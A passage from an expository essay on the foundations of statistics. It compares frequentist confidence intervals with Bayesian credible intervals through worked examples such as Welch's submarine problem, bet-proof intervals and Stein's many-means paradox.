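Morey and colleagues use an example, adapted from a problem that the statistician B. L. Welch published in 1939, in which the same criterion leads to a poor choice. A 10-metre submersible has lost contact with its ship, and the rescuers have one chance to drop a line onto its hatch, which is exactly halfway along the craft at an unknown position θ. Two bubbles rise to the surface. Each comes from a random point on the craft, so it is equally likely to appear anywhere within 5 metres of the hatch.

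Let d be the distance between the bubbles. The hatch must be within 5 metres of both, so it is within 5 − d/2 metres of their midpoint. The hatch therefore lies somewhere in a 1-metre stretch if the bubbles are 9 metres apart, but in a 9.5-metre stretch if they are half a metre apart.

Four statisticians on board each propose a 50% confidence procedure. All four centre the interval on the midpoint:

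1. The midpoint is within 1.46 metres of the hatch in half of all samples, so the first statistician always goes 1.46 metres to each side.
2. Each bubble is equally likely to be on either side of the hatch, so the two are on opposite sides half the time. The second statistician uses the interval from one bubble to the other.
3. The third does the same, but removes any impossible positions, which occur when the bubbles are more than 5 metres apart. Reversing the most powerful one-sided tests gives this interval too.
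4. The fourth has a flat prior. The posterior is then flat over all the possible positions, and the interval is the middle half of them.

Among samples with a particular d, the midpoint is equally likely to be anywhere within 5 − d/2 metres of the hatch. An interval that extends a metres to each side of the midpoint therefore contains the hatch in a share a/(5 − d/2) of these samples, or in all of them if a is at least 5 − d/2. When the bubbles are 0.5 metres apart, this share is 1.46/4.75 = 31% for the first procedure, 0.25/4.75 = 5% for the second and third, and 50% for the fourth.

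| Procedure | Success rate, bubbles 0.5 m apart | Success rate, bubbles 9 m apart | Average length | How often it includes a point 2 m from the hatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed length | 31% | 100% | 2.93 m | 35% |
| Bubble to bubble | 5% | 100% | 3.33 m | 42% |
| Most powerful | 5% | 100% | 2.50 m | 30% |
| Flat prior | 50% | 50% | 3.33 m | 39% |

The third procedure can even give the same interval in two situations with very different success rates. Bubbles at 1 and 1.5 metres give an interval from 1 to 1.5, which has a 5% success rate. Bubbles at −3.5 and 6 metres give the same interval, but there it covers every possible position, so it can't miss. Rescuers who were told only the interval and its 50% level couldn't tell which situation they were in.

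Yet the third procedure is the best of the four by Neyman's criterion, which compares how often procedures include false positions. Morey and colleagues found that it included them least often at every distance from the hatch. The flat-prior procedure also did worse than the first. Welch had made the same kind of comparison in 1939 and concluded that the flat-prior interval was not the best way to set confidence limits.

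Sufficiency does not help here, because no summary shorter than the positions of the two bubbles is sufficient, and all four procedures already use only those positions.

### Comparing like with like

The repair that works uses an ancillary statistic, a feature of the data whose distribution is the same for every θ. The distance between the bubbles is ancillary. It determines how closely the midpoint locates the hatch, though by itself it carries no information about where the hatch is. Fisher recommended conditioning on the ancillary statistic, which means judging an inference only against samples in which that statistic has the observed value.

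If we require a 50% success rate at every distance, the interval must extend half of 5 − d/2 to each side. This is the flat-prior interval, as we would expect from Welch and Peers's result for location models, but the derivation uses no prior.

Fraser (2004), in *Ancillaries and Conditional Inference*, explains why judging by power or average length leads to a different choice. In an example based on one by the statistician David Cox, a laboratory is randomly assigned either a precise instrument for measuring θ, with a standard deviation of 1, or a crude one, with a standard deviation of 100. The natural 95% intervals extend 1.96 to each side for the precise instrument and 196 for the crude one, so their average length is 198. If they extend 5 and 164 instead, coverage is almost 100% with the precise instrument and 90% with the crude one. The average coverage is still 95%, but the average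 length falls to 169. Fraser imagines a consultant who advertises shorter 95% intervals than the competition, and who achieves this by giving clients with good instruments needlessly long intervals and clients with bad instruments intervals that are too short.

The most powerful procedure for the submarine makes a similar trade-off. In the quarter of samples where the bubbles are more than 5 metres apart, a short interval covers every possible position, so the procedure always succeeds. It can therefore succeed in only a third of the remaining samples and still achieve its stated coverage.

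For Welch's problem, Fraser gives the symmetrical procedure with the shortest average length. Its interval always contains either every possible value or none. For the submarine at the 50% level, the interval contains every possible position if the bubbles are more than 2.93 metres apart, and is empty otherwise. The average length is only 2.36 metres, but half of the intervals are empty and so are known to miss.

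This would sometimes be sensible. A salvage company that wanted to find half of a thousand sunken craft with the least searching should skip those whose bubbles were close together. The rescuers have only one craft to find, so they can't make up for missing it by finding others. Fraser thinks such results count against judging procedures by their average over all samples, while Welch took them as a reason not to condition. Fraser has the better argument if the aim is to describe the uncertainty in one set of data. But his reason for conditioning doesn't come from coverage theory. Under that theory, the repaired interval is allowed but ranks below the one it replaces.

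Conditioning also needs a suitable ancillary statistic, and sometimes there is more than one. Berger (2024), in *Learning Statistics From Counterexamples*, gives an example from Debabrata Basu. Pairs of measurements (x, y) follow normal distributions with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation ρ is unknown. The x values alone have the same distribution for every ρ, and so do the y values, so each set is ancillary. Conditioning on the x values suggests the estimate Σxy/Σx², while conditioning on the y values suggests Σxy/Σy², which generally differs. Casella, in *Conditional Inference from Confidence Sets*, finds no general method for choosing the right comparison group, in Fisher's work or since. A Bayesian avoids this choice by conditioning on all the data, but has to choose a prior.

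### Are the examples rigged?

Spanos (2012), in *Revisiting the Berger location model*, defends confidence intervals by attacking the examples used against them. He discusses a simplified version of Welch's problem, which Berger also uses. Two observations are each equally likely to be θ − 1 or θ + 1. If they differ, θ must be their midpoint. If they are the same, the procedure estimates θ as one less than their common value. Its coverage is 75%, but it is always right when the observations differ and right only half the time when they agree.

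We can get the 75% figure by counting samples with θ fixed. There are four equally likely samples: both observations high, both low, and two with one of each. The procedure is right in all of them except when both are low, so it succeeds in 75% of samples whatever the value of θ. Spanos objects that the figure depends on giving θ a probability, which a frequentist may not do, but this count doesn't assign one.

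He also calls the example "rigged" because the range of possible observations depends on θ, which lets the data rule out values with certainty. The same is true of the failing devices and the submarine. With Fraser's two instruments, however, a normal error can be any size, so nobody can be certain that a particular interval has missed. The consultant's 95% is still misleading for both kinds of client.

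Finally, Spanos says that a proper confidence interval should be optimal by some criterion, or at least shrink towards a single point as the sample grows. Jaynes's bad interval, which is based on the average, passes this minimum test because it narrows as the number of devices increases, yet the share of samples in which it is impossible rises from 2.7% towards 5%. Requiring optimality does exclude Jaynes's interval, but for the submarine it favours an interval with a 5% success rate when the bubbles are half a metre apart.

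### A quantity that cannot be negative

Impossible intervals also arise in ordinary measurements with normal errors. Suppose θ is a mass, so it can't be below 0, and an instrument gives a reading x with a standard error of 1, which can be negative because of error. The usual 95% interval is x plus or minus 1.96, and a physicist would naturally cut off any part of it below 0. The cut removes only impossible values, so coverage is still exactly 95% for every possible θ. But if the reading is below −1.96, the interval is empty. When θ is 0, this happens 2.5% of the time.

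Psychologists can run into the same problem when they estimate how much of the variation in an outcome is due to differences between groups, a share that can't be negative. Morey and colleagues examined a confidence interval for this share that the psychologist James Steiger had recommended. In their example, which had three groups of ten people, the 68% interval ran from 0 to 0.01 when the groups' averages were unusually close together. When the averages were very slightly closer, the 68% interval was empty but the 70% interval was not. If the groups don't really differ, 16% of studies will give an empty 68% interval.

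Some statisticians interpret an empty interval as a warning that the model is wrong. This is reasonable up to a point, because if θ can't be negative, the chance of a reading of −2.5 or less is at most 0.6%, and the physicist should probably check the instrument. But a reading of −1.9 gives an interval from 0 to 0.06, which looks very precise even though the instrument has a standard error of 1. Morey and colleagues, following the statistician Andrew Gelman, object that an interval can't serve as both a warning about the model and a measure of precision, because it looks most precise when it is nearly empty.

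Another reply is that a bounded parameter needs a different type of interval. Mayo (1981), in *In Defense of Neyman-Pearson Theory*, considers a case raised by the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld. An observation X is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and θ, and the best two-sided 95% interval for θ runs from X to 20X. If X is 10, the interval runs from 10 to 200. If we then learn that θ can't exceed 15, the interval is certain to contain θ because it covers every possible value. Mayo accepts that it is still the best two-sided interval, but questions whether a two-sided interval is still appropriate. A one-sided interval isn't necessarily safer, because it can be empty. The 95% lower limit is X/0.95, so the interval runs from 10.5 to 15 when X is 10, but contains no values when X is above 14.25.

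With a single reading of a mass, sufficiency and conditioning have nothing to offer, because the reading is already sufficient and there is no ancillary statistic to condition on. But Neyman's method leaves the statistician free to choose which 95% of samples to assign to each θ. The usual choice is every reading within 1.96 of θ, and a reading of −2.5 is then in none of the sets. In 1998 the physicists Gary Feldman and Robert Cousins proposed another choice. For each θ, they ranked the possible readings by the ratio

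f(x | θ) / f(x | θ̂),

where θ̂ is the possible value with the highest likelihood, and included the highest-ranked readings until they had 95% of the probability. For any negative reading θ̂ is 0, so the ratio for θ = 0 is 1, the highest it can be. The interval therefore always includes 0 after a negative reading and is never empty.

The following table compares these intervals with the shortest 95% credible intervals from a prior that is flat above 0.

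| Reading | Usual interval, cut at 0 | Feldman and Cousins | Flat prior above 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.04 to 3.96 | 0.35 to 3.96 | 0.20 to 3.80 |
| −1 | 0 to 0.96 | 0 to 1.10 | 0 to 1.41 |
| −1.9 | 0 to 0.06 | 0 to 0.65 | 0 to 1.08 |
| −2.5 | empty | 0 to 0.50 | 0 to 0.92 |

Both alternatives still get narrower as the reading falls further below 0. Some narrowing is justified, because a lower reading is stronger evidence for a small θ. After a reading of −1, the likelihood of θ = 0.5 is 54% of the likelihood of θ = 0, and after a reading of −2.5 it is 25%.

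Feldman and Cousins kept the coverage at 95%, so coverage is no reason to choose between their interval and the one that can be empty. Power doesn't favour their interval either, because for any θ above 0 the usual two-sided test is the most powerful of the tests that reject a false value at least as often as a true one. The flat-prior interval has coverage above 95% when θ is small, but its coverage falls to about 93% when θ is near 3.3. A physicist who insists on 95% coverage at every θ would have to reject it, even though it gives the most believable answer to a reading of −2.5.

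## When is it right to put 95% belief in a computed interval?

Unlike an empty interval, most computed intervals could contain the true value of θ. The interval from 0.04 to 3.96 contains only possible values, and it uses all the information about θ in the 25 readings. People still disagree about whether a reader should be 95% sure that θ is inside it. Neyman thought that the confidence level never justifies such a belief. Many Bayesians think the right degree of belief depends on the prior, and some philosophers think it is 95% unless the reader knows something that sets this interval apart from others like it.

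### Procedures, priors and reference classes

Neyman's refusal followed from his definition of probability as a proportion in the long run. Neyman (1977) explained his views again, without the mathematics, in *Frequentist probability and frequentist statistics*, forty years after he introduced confidence intervals. He was partly answering a critic who thought his procedures were artificial and couldn't use all the available information. Neyman called what a statistician does with an interval "inductive behaviour". The statistician acts as if θ lies between the limits, regardless of how strongly they believe it in a particular case, because people who follow this rule are seldom wrong.

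Mayo defends the refusal but tries to give the single result more meaning. The 95% lower limit for an estimate of 2 is 0.36. If θ were 0.36, about 95% of estimates would be below 2, and if θ were smaller, even more would. Mayo concludes that the claim "θ is above 0.36" has passed a severe test, because the study would probably have produced a lower estimate if the claim were false. For Mayo, the 95% measures how severe the test was, not the probability that the claim is true.

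This reading is coherent, but it leaves out how the true values are distributed, which can matter. In the earlier example of many laboratories whose true values clustered around 0, the interval computed from an estimate of 4 contained θ only 48% of the time. Mayo replies that how often hypotheses of some kind are true doesn't show how well anyone has tested this one. That is correct, but a funder choosing which of these laboratories' results to build on would lose money by relying on the 95% figure.

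Bayesians such as Jaynes and Lindley would put 95% belief in the interval only if a prior they could defend gave it a posterior probability of 95%. They disagreed about what makes a prior defensible. Jaynes looked for priors that anyone with the same information should adopt, while Lindley thought a prior expressed a person's own opinion. The statistician John Pratt (1977) argued in *'Decisions' as Statistical Evidence and Birnbaum's 'Confidence Concept'* that people should be able to use an inference to make decisions, and that Bayesian theory has no real competitor as an account of how an individual should decide. He joked about statisticians who claim to be happy with empty confidence intervals because such intervals "are not to have confidence in". He also warned Bayesians about improper priors.

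One of Pratt's examples shows why a procedure's reliability can be a poor guide to a single result. Suppose θ is either 0 or 5, and a reading has a standard error of 1. Choosing the value closer to the reading is right 99.4% of the time. But a reading of 2.5 is equally likely under both values, so it favors neither. If the reading is 2.6, the procedure chooses 5 and its success rate is still 99.4%, but a Bayesian who began with equal probabilities would be only 62% sure of 5.

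If 95% of the balls in an urn are white and someone draws one without looking, it seems reasonable to be 95% sure that it is white. Henry Kyburg and other defenders of this kind of reasoning, called "direct inference", applied it to intervals. They argued that if 95% of the intervals from a procedure contain θ, and we know nothing that sets this one apart from the rest, we should be 95% sure that it contains θ.

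Every interval belongs to many classes, and the degree of belief can depend on which class is used. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. In *Bayesians, Frequentists, and Physicists*, the statistician Efron imagines that a coin toss decides whether a researcher takes 25 or 100 readings, each with a standard deviation of 1. The average plus or minus 0.262 is then a 90% confidence interval, but it covers θ in 81% of samples of 25 and 99% of samples of 100. A researcher who knows that the sample size was 25 can place the interval in the class of all such intervals, which gives 90% belief, or in the class of those from 25 readings, which gives 81%.

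Fisher answered that a probability applies to a single case only if we can't recognise a subset of cases with a different probability. In the example, the samples of 25 are a recognisable subset, so nobody who knows the sample size should use 90%. Casella recounts that Fisher used the same idea against Welch's test for comparing two means. Among samples whose two estimated variances were equal, the test rejected a true hypothesis more often than its stated rate.

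Kyburg let a narrower class replace a wider one only if we know enough about the narrower class to contradict the wider figure. Without this condition, we would always end up with the narrowest class, which contains only the interval itself, and that interval either covers θ or doesn't. Among all studies with an estimate of exactly 2, the share of intervals that contain θ depends on how the true values vary from study to study. Someone who knows nothing about that variation can say only that the share is between 0% and 100%. This doesn't contradict 95%, so Kyburg would keep the 95%. Someone who knows that the true values cluster around 0 should switch to 91%.

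The philosopher Isaac Levi objected that beliefs formed in this way can conflict with Bayes' theorem. There is also a practical worry, because someone who applies direct inference to the confidence limits at every level, not just 95%, ends up with a complete distribution for θ. In this example, it is a normal curve centred on 2 with a standard deviation of 1, the same as the flat-prior posterior. A person with no view about how θ varies would then act exactly like someone with a flat prior, and would give θ a 50% chance of being above 2.

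### Betting against an interval

In 1959 the statistician Robert Buehler turned the search for recognisable subsets into a betting game, which G. K. Robinson later refined. Müller and Norets (2016), in *Credibility of Confidence Sets in Nonstandard Econometric Problems*, use a version in which an inspector checks a statistician's intervals. For a 95% interval, it works like this:

1. The statistician announces the procedure.
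2. The data arrive. The inspector sees the data and the interval, but doesn't know θ.
3. She may pass, or she may stake £1 that the interval has missed. If it has, she wins £19. If it contains θ, she loses her £1.
4. For each possible θ, we work out her average winnings over repeated samples.

These odds are fair if the interval has a 95% chance of containing θ. The interval fails the test if the inspector has a strategy that wins on average whatever θ is. Let q be the probability that she bets, and m the share of her bets in which the interval has missed. Both may depend on θ. Her average winnings are

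q · [19m − (1 − m)] = 20q · (m − 0.05).

So she wins on average at every θ only if she can pick out a set of samples in which the miss rate is always above 5%. Such a set is a recognisable subset in Fisher's sense.

Basu invented a procedure that fails badly. Suppose θ is between 0 and 1, and a computer draws a random number unrelated to θ. If the number is below 0.05, the statistician reports that θ is in the lower half of the range. If it is above 0.95, the statistician reports the upper half, and otherwise the whole range. Whatever θ is, the reported interval contains it 95% of the time. But the inspector can bet against the report whenever it gives half the range. This happens in 10% of samples, and half of those reports are wrong, so she gains an average of £9 per bet.

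A subtler failure comes from David Cox's example of two instruments, which Fraser used with standard deviations of 1 and 100. In Müller and Norets's version, the standard deviation S is 1 or 5, with equal probability, and the researcher knows which instrument they have used. The natural 95% interval is the reading plus or minus 1.96S. Another 95% procedure uses 2.58S for the good instrument and 1.70S for the poor one:

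| Instrument | Natural interval | Its coverage | Alternative interval | Its coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S = 1 | ±1.96 | 95% | ±2.58 | 99% |
| S = 5 | ±9.80 | 95% | ±8.50 | 91% |
| Average | ±5.88 | 95% | ±5.54 | 95% |

The alternative is shorter on average and never empty, and neither of its intervals looks strange. But unlike the natural interval, it lets the inspector profit by betting whenever the researcher has used the poor instrument. Her average gain is then 19 × 0.089 − 0.911, or about 78 pence per bet, whatever θ is. She would still profit on average at odds of 11 to 1, but not at 10 to 1.

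### Which intervals are safe?

Müller and Norets call an interval "bet-proof" if no betting strategy wins on average at every θ. The main result of the earlier research, as they summarise it, is that an interval is bet-proof at the 95% level if and only if it contains a 95% credible set under some prior.

One direction has a short proof. Suppose that, under some prior, the interval has a posterior probability of at least 95% for every possible data set. Average the inspector's winnings over the prior as well as over the samples. Whenever she bets, the posterior probability of a miss is at most 5%, so the expected gain from the bet is at most

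19 × 0.05 − 0.95 = 0.

Her overall average therefore can't be positive. It would be positive if she won on average at every θ, so no strategy can win on average at every θ.

For the other direction, suppose that θ and the data each have finitely many possible values. Each betting strategy has a list of average winnings, one for each θ, which we can plot as a point. Mixing strategies at random fills a region without dents, as it did for the risks in Wald's theorem. If no strategy wins on average at every θ, this region doesn't overlap the one where all the averages are positive, and we can draw a plane between the two. The coefficients of the plane, rescaled to add up to 1, are a prior under which no strategy has positive average winnings. This is true even of a strategy that bets only when one particular data set appears, so the posterior probability of a miss is at most 5% for each data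 set that can occur under this prior.

Many confidence intervals match credible intervals only under an improper prior, which the first proof doesn't cover. That proof averages the winnings over the prior, and the average may not exist when the prior's total is infinite. This gap matters because in 1963 Buehler and A. P. Feddersen found a subset of cases in which intervals based on the t distribution have a different probability. Fisher had written that there was "no possibility of recognizing any subset of cases" like that.

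A version of their example needs only two readings from a normal distribution whose mean and standard deviation are both unknown. The mean lies between the two readings half the time, so the range between them is a 50% confidence interval. It is also a 50% credible interval under the usual improper prior, which is flat in the mean and in the logarithm of the standard deviation. Lawrence Brown showed in 1967 that, whatever the mean and standard deviation, the interval covers the mean in at least two-thirds of the samples in which the sum of the readings is at most 2.41 times their difference, ignoring signs.

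Coverage in the remaining samples must then be below 50%. It is zero if the mean is 0, and approaches 50% as the mean moves many standard deviations from 0. An inspector who bets at even odds that the interval misses the mean in these samples therefore always wins on average, but her profit may be arbitrarily small. Robinson proved that no strategy against a t interval can guarantee a fixed minimum profit per bet. He concluded that a sensible test should reject an interval only if a strategy guarantees such a profit. The interval from 0.04 to 3.96, where the standard deviation is known, passes even the stricter test.

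When Casella reviewed this work, nobody had proved an exact condition that covered improper priors. He expected that an interval would avoid a guaranteed minimum loss exactly when it is a limit of Bayesian intervals. *Coherent frequentism* (2009) also favours some tolerance, allowing a decision maker to rely on a 95% interval if odds of 19 to 1 are approximately fair given the available information. They may ignore subsets in which coverage is slightly too low, but may not rely on intervals that are pathological or leave out important information. This tolerance seems reasonable for the t interval. It would be harder to justify for Cox's alternative, which is wrong nearly twice as often as stated whenever the researcher has the poor instrument.

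### Two tests on economists' intervals

Müller and Norets applied the betting test to intervals used in economics. Suppose economists want to know how an extra year of schooling affects earnings. People who stay in school longer also differ in other ways, so economists look for an "instrument", such as living near a college, that affects earnings only by changing how long people study. An instrument is weak if it barely changes schooling.

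The Anderson–Rubin interval has 95% coverage however weak the instrument is, but to achieve this it sometimes includes every possible value of the effect. Müller and Norets proved that no procedure with exactly 95% coverage at every θ can be bet-proof if it has a positive probability of including every possible value. Intervals that include every value never miss, so the others must miss more than 5% of the time, and the inspector can bet against those. Basu's random number fails for the same reason.

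The problem can be large. In Müller and Norets's model with one instrument, if the instrument has no effect on schooling, the interval includes everything in 85% of samples. Arithmetic then gives the coverage of the rest:

(0.95 − 0.85)/0.15 ≈ 0.66.

The figure uses unrounded inputs. An economist who reports a 95% interval that rules something out would then be right only two-thirds of the time. The inspector's advantage shrinks as the instrument gets stronger. Müller and Norets found that at odds of 9 to 1, she had almost no way to profit without risking an average loss at some other instrument strength.

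With several instruments, the interval can also be empty or misleadingly short. In one example with three fairly weak instruments, it was empty in about 1.2% of samples. In another 2.7% of samples, it was shorter than the interval from the standard method, which is not designed for weak instruments. An economist who saw such a short interval would probably think the data were very informative.

Another of their applications concerns how quickly the effects of a shock fade in a time series, such as an exchange rate. If they fade very slowly, the usual large-sample approximations fail, and economists use one type of interval developed by Donald Andrews or another developed by Bruce Hansen. Neither type was bet-proof. When the effects lasted a long time, the inspector could win substantial amounts, even at odds less favourable to her than 19 to 1.

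Müller and Norets also constructed replacement intervals by starting with a credible set from a fairly vague prior and adding just enough values to bring coverage up to 95% at every θ. For the time series, the replacement was shorter on average than Andrews's interval, by up to 11%, and Hansen's, by up to 7%. For weak instruments, it was often longer than the Anderson–Rubin interval, by 20% in one case, because the Anderson–Rubin interval understates the uncertainty.

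Müller and Norets give an argument of Robinson's for why a Bayesian should add values to a credible set for the sake of coverage. It depends on having many readers, whose priors may differ. If a procedure has at least 95% coverage at every θ, its average coverage is also at least 95% under every reader's prior. So before seeing the data, no reader has grounds to expect the procedure to be unreliable, however much they disagree about θ. A 95% credible set based on one person's prior may have lower average coverage under someone else's.

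### The flat prior's own reliability

A Bayesian interval can also misstate how often it is right. Take again the mass that can't be negative, with a reading x and a standard error of 1. A Bayesian with a flat prior above 0 wants an upper bound u that has a 90% posterior probability of being above θ. Write Φ(z) for the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The posterior is a normal curve centred on x, cut off at 0 and rescaled, so its total area before rescaling is Φ(x). The probability above u must be 10%:

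[1 − Φ(u − x)] / Φ(x) = 0.1.

Solving for u gives

u = x + Φ⁻¹(1 − 0.1 · Φ(x)).

Φ(x) is always less than 1, so the expression in brackets is always greater than 0.9. Since 90% of the normal distribution lies below 1.28, u is always greater than x + 1.28, which is the ordinary 90% confidence bound. That bound is at or above θ in exactly 90% of samples, whatever θ is, and u is above θ in all of those samples. For some readings just below θ − 1.28, the ordinary bound is below θ but u is still above it. The flat-prior bound therefore covers θ more than 90% of the time at every θ.

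| True θ | Coverage of the 90% flat-prior bound |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.2% |
| 2 | 93.0% |
| 3 | 90.5% |

This bound is safe under Robinson's rules, which let the inspector bet only that an interval has missed. Robinson chose them because a confidence level is only a minimum. Buehler had also let the inspector bet in favour of the interval. The inspector could then stake £9 to win £1 that θ is below the bound, at every reading. Her average gain would be 92 pence if θ were 1 and 5 pence if θ were 3, and she would not lose on average at any value of θ. By Buehler's standard, a Bayesian who really regards 9 to 1 as fair is making a mistake.

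This happens because the prior is improper. Under a proper prior, a 90% bound must have exactly 90% coverage on average over the prior, so its coverage can't exceed 90% for every θ. A prior spread evenly from 0 to 100 would give almost the same bounds for ordinary readings. But its bounds would always be below 100, so they would usually miss a θ very close to 100. These misses would balance the extra coverage elsewhere, but that doesn't help a physicist who is sure that the mass is small, because the misses occur near 100.

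Some statisticians would accept the bound anyway. Casella thinks the stated confidence should be a posterior probability, possibly from an improper prior, and prefers coverage to be at least that high. The flat-prior bound meets both conditions. It is cautious, which matters for some uses. For example, a physicist who wants to rule out large masses will do so less often than they could.

Efron adds that the correct upper limit depends on whether 0 is a special value. If the particle might well have no mass, the prior should give θ = 0 some probability of its own. For a reading of −0.5, one prior of this kind gives a 95% upper limit of about 1.15, and Feldman and Cousins's frequentist method gives about the same. But the Bayesian analysis also gives a 69% probability that θ is 0 or close to it, which could change what physicists look for next. The frequentist method doesn't give such a probability,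 so two people can agree on a 95% limit and still have very different beliefs about θ.

### What does the bettor know?

In recent work on "epistemic confidence", Yudi Pawitan, Hangbin Lee and Youngjo Lee defend attaching the confidence level to the observed interval without a prior. They imagine a betting market in which outsiders can exploit any information that an interval leaves out. They argue that confidence based on the full likelihood is safe from this, because the likelihood contains all the information in the data and so leaves no relevant subset to exploit. In Cox's example, the full likelihood takes account of which instrument the researcher used, so it leads to the natural interval, whose 95% coverage holds for each instrument separately.

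This protects against someone who makes better use of the same data, but not against a bettor who knows something about θ from elsewhere. The statistician Andrew Gelman raised this issue in *How to interpret confidence intervals?*, where he wrote that a confidence interval has its usual Bayesian interpretation "only with flat prior". A commenter who taught statistics replied that, in standard problems, students could interpret a computed interval as bet-proof without mentioning priors. Gelman answered that he could make money betting that the true effect of the childhood programme was below the estimated 42%, using only public information about earlier programmes.

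Both are right, because they concern different bettors. In the earlier example, where estimates have a standard error of 1, an inspector might think θ is probably near 0 and bet against the usual 95% interval whenever the estimate is above 3. If θ is 1, all such intervals miss, and she gains an average of 43 pence per sample, counting the samples in which she doesn't bet. If θ is 4, she loses an average of 34 pence per sample. Her strategy doesn't win at every θ, so the interval is still bet-proof. But she doesn't need to win at every θ if she has good reason to think that values like 4 are rare.

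Another commenter was also right to object that bet-proofness doesn't really concern a single computed interval, because it averages over the samples that might have occurred. The test rules out procedures whose level nobody should trust, but passing it doesn't oblige anyone to be 95% sure of a particular interval. By the theorem, an interval that passes contains a 95% credible set under some prior, but that prior may not be the reader's.

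*Non-parametric finite-sample credible intervals with one-dimensional priors* (Ritmeester, 2026) presents 95% intervals in which someone who knows the interval but hasn't inspected the data can rightly put at least 95% belief. With an ordinary 95% credible interval, this belief is right even for someone who has seen all the data. With a 95% confidence interval, it is in general right only for someone who has seen neither the data nor the interval.

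Suppose a doctor wants to know the share θ of patients whose blood pressure is below 140. A full Bayesian analysis needs a prior over all possible distributions of blood pressure, which is hard to specify, but Ritmeester's method needs only a prior for θ. A computer counts how many patients in the sample are below 140 and, without using anything else about the readings, applies Bayes' theorem to find a 95% interval. With 7 patients out of 10 and a flat prior, the interval could be the familiar one from 0.39 to 0.89.

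The reader doesn't know the count, but the guarantee still holds. Write m for the count and s for the interval that the reader sees. The reader's belief that θ is in s is an average over the counts that could have produced s:

P(θ in s | s) = Σ P(θ in s | m) · P(m | s).

By construction, P(θ in s | m) is at least 95% for each of these counts, so the average is too. But the guarantee can fail if the reader looks at the readings themselves. For example, if most of the seven lower readings were only just below 140, doctors might reasonably estimate a smaller θ than they would from the count alone.

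For some problems, the intervals are much wider than a Bayesian would need. Ritmeester also gives a method for estimating the mean of a quantity with known limits. It adds random noise to the sample average and relies on a general inequality about averages. In large samples, its 95% intervals are about 49% wider than frequentist intervals based on the same inequality, and at least twice as wide as fully Bayesian ones. The method also doesn't settle the dispute over priors, because its guarantee doesn't cover a reader whose prior for θ differs from the one used in the calculation.

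### Inside and outside the model

Kass thinks both sides have exaggerated the importance of this argument. In his view, random samples, confidence intervals and posterior probabilities all belong to a theoretical world, which may or may not resemble the world that produced the data. In that theoretical world, a future interval has a 95% probability of covering the mean. This probability can apply to a single event, so nobody needs to imagine endless repetitions. The Bayesian statement about a particular interval is equally valid there, given the prior.

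Applying either statement requires treating the observed average as if it were a value of the random variable in the model. Kass calls the conclusions "subjunctive" because they describe what would follow if the assumptions were true. He argues that frequentists were bothered less by the prior than by the Bayesian claim to reach strong conclusions with almost no logical difficulty, when the gap between model and data remains for everyone.

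It is easy to see how much this gap can matter. The interval from 0.04 to 3.96 assumes that the errors in the 25 readings are independent. Suppose that a small calibration error affects them all, so that the errors of any two readings have a correlation of 0.1. The true standard error of the average is then

√(1 + 24 × 0.1) = 1.84,

instead of 1. The interval still extends 1.96 to each side, so it covers θ only 71% of the time. The flat-prior credible interval is the same interval, so a Bayesian who trusts the model is just as overconfident. Compared with this, the difference between the two interpretations of 95% seems minor.

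But Kass's approach doesn't settle disputes within the model. In Cox's example, the model is exactly right, and the alternative interval has 95% coverage averaged over both instruments and 91% with the poor one. Both figures are correct in the theoretical world. Someone who has just used the poor instrument has to choose between them, and the betting test gives a reason to choose 91%.

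## What do flat priors do when there are many unknowns?

For the 25 readings, the flat prior gave a credible interval with exactly 95% coverage. Suppose a researcher measures 100 different quantities, μ₁ to μ₁₀₀, once each, with independent normal errors of standard deviation 1. With a flat prior on every mean, each μᵢ has a normal posterior centred on its own reading xᵢ, and the interval xᵢ ± 1.96 still has exactly 95% coverage for that mean. However, the flat prior can cause problems for questions about all the means together.

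### The size of a hundred means

In 1959 the statistician Charles Stein considered the sum of the squared means,

ψ = μ₁² + μ₂² + … + μ₁₀₀²,

which measures how far the means are from 0 overall. Suppose its true value is 100. The error in a reading makes its square larger than μᵢ² by 1 on average, so the squares of the readings add up to about 200. The maximum-likelihood estimate of each mean is its reading, so the maximum-likelihood estimate of ψ is 200, twice the true value.

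The flat-prior posterior is further off. It treats each μᵢ as xᵢ plus an uncertainty with variance 1, and squaring this adds another 1 per mean:

E(ψ | x) = Σ(xᵢ² + 1) = 200 + 100 = 300.

The posterior variance is Σ(4xᵢ² + 2) = 1,000, so the standard deviation is about 32. The 95% credible interval runs from 241 to 365, and in repeated samples such intervals would almost never contain 100.

A frequentist can instead use S, the sum of the squared readings, whose distribution depends on the means only through ψ. The average of S is ψ + 100, where the 100 comes from noise, so subtracting 100 from the observed value of 200 gives an estimate of 100 for ψ. Applying Neyman's method to S gives a 95% confidence interval from about 57 to 153, which doesn't overlap the credible interval.

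The problem gets worse as more quantities are measured. *Overall Objective Priors* (Berger, Bernardo and Sun, 2015) considers the average of the squared means instead of the sum. As the number of means grows, the flat-prior posterior for this average concentrates more and more tightly around a value 2 above the truth. A proper prior doesn't help if it is very wide. For example, with a normal prior of standard deviation 10 on each mean, the posterior mean of ψ is 295.

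The cause is geometrical. We can treat the 100 means as one point in a 100-dimensional space, where ψ is the squared distance from the origin. The volume within a distance r of the origin is proportional to r¹⁰⁰, so if we spread probability evenly over a ball, 99.997% of it lies in the outermost tenth of the radius. A prior that is flat in every mean is therefore proportional to ψ⁴⁹ on the scale of ψ, and it gives the range from 200 to 400 about 10¹⁵ times as much weight as 100 to 200. With one unknown, flatness also depended on the scale, but the data could easily outweigh the difference.

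The readings also contain information that inference with a flat prior doesn't use. If the means came from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10, S would be about 10,100, and a value of 200 would be practically impossible. An S of 200 is strong evidence that the means are much closer to 0. But with a flat prior, each mean is inferred separately, so the other 99 readings have no effect on the inference about the first.

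Stein aimed the example at Fisher's fiducial method, which gives the same distribution for the means as the flat prior. *A geometric formulation of fiducial probability* (2012) replies that he chose the wrong fiducial distribution for ψ, and reports Stein's own remark that a more reasonable one leads to confidence intervals. Either way, the example is awkward for the claim that frequentists have a hidden flat prior. A frequentist can report xᵢ ± 1.96 for each mean and 57 to 153 for ψ. The flat prior gives the same intervals for the hundred means but a very different one for ψ.

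### Shrinking the estimates

The readings can also be improved as estimates of the individual means. In 1961 Willard James and Stein proposed multiplying every reading by the same factor. For m means, the estimate is

μ̂ᵢ = (1 − (m − 2)/S) · xᵢ.

With 100 means and S = 200, the factor is 0.51. If there are at least three means, the James–Stein estimates have a lower expected total squared error than the readings, whatever the true means are. The readings are the maximum-likelihood estimates and also the mode and mean of the flat-prior posterior, so the James–Stein estimates improve on all three by this measure.

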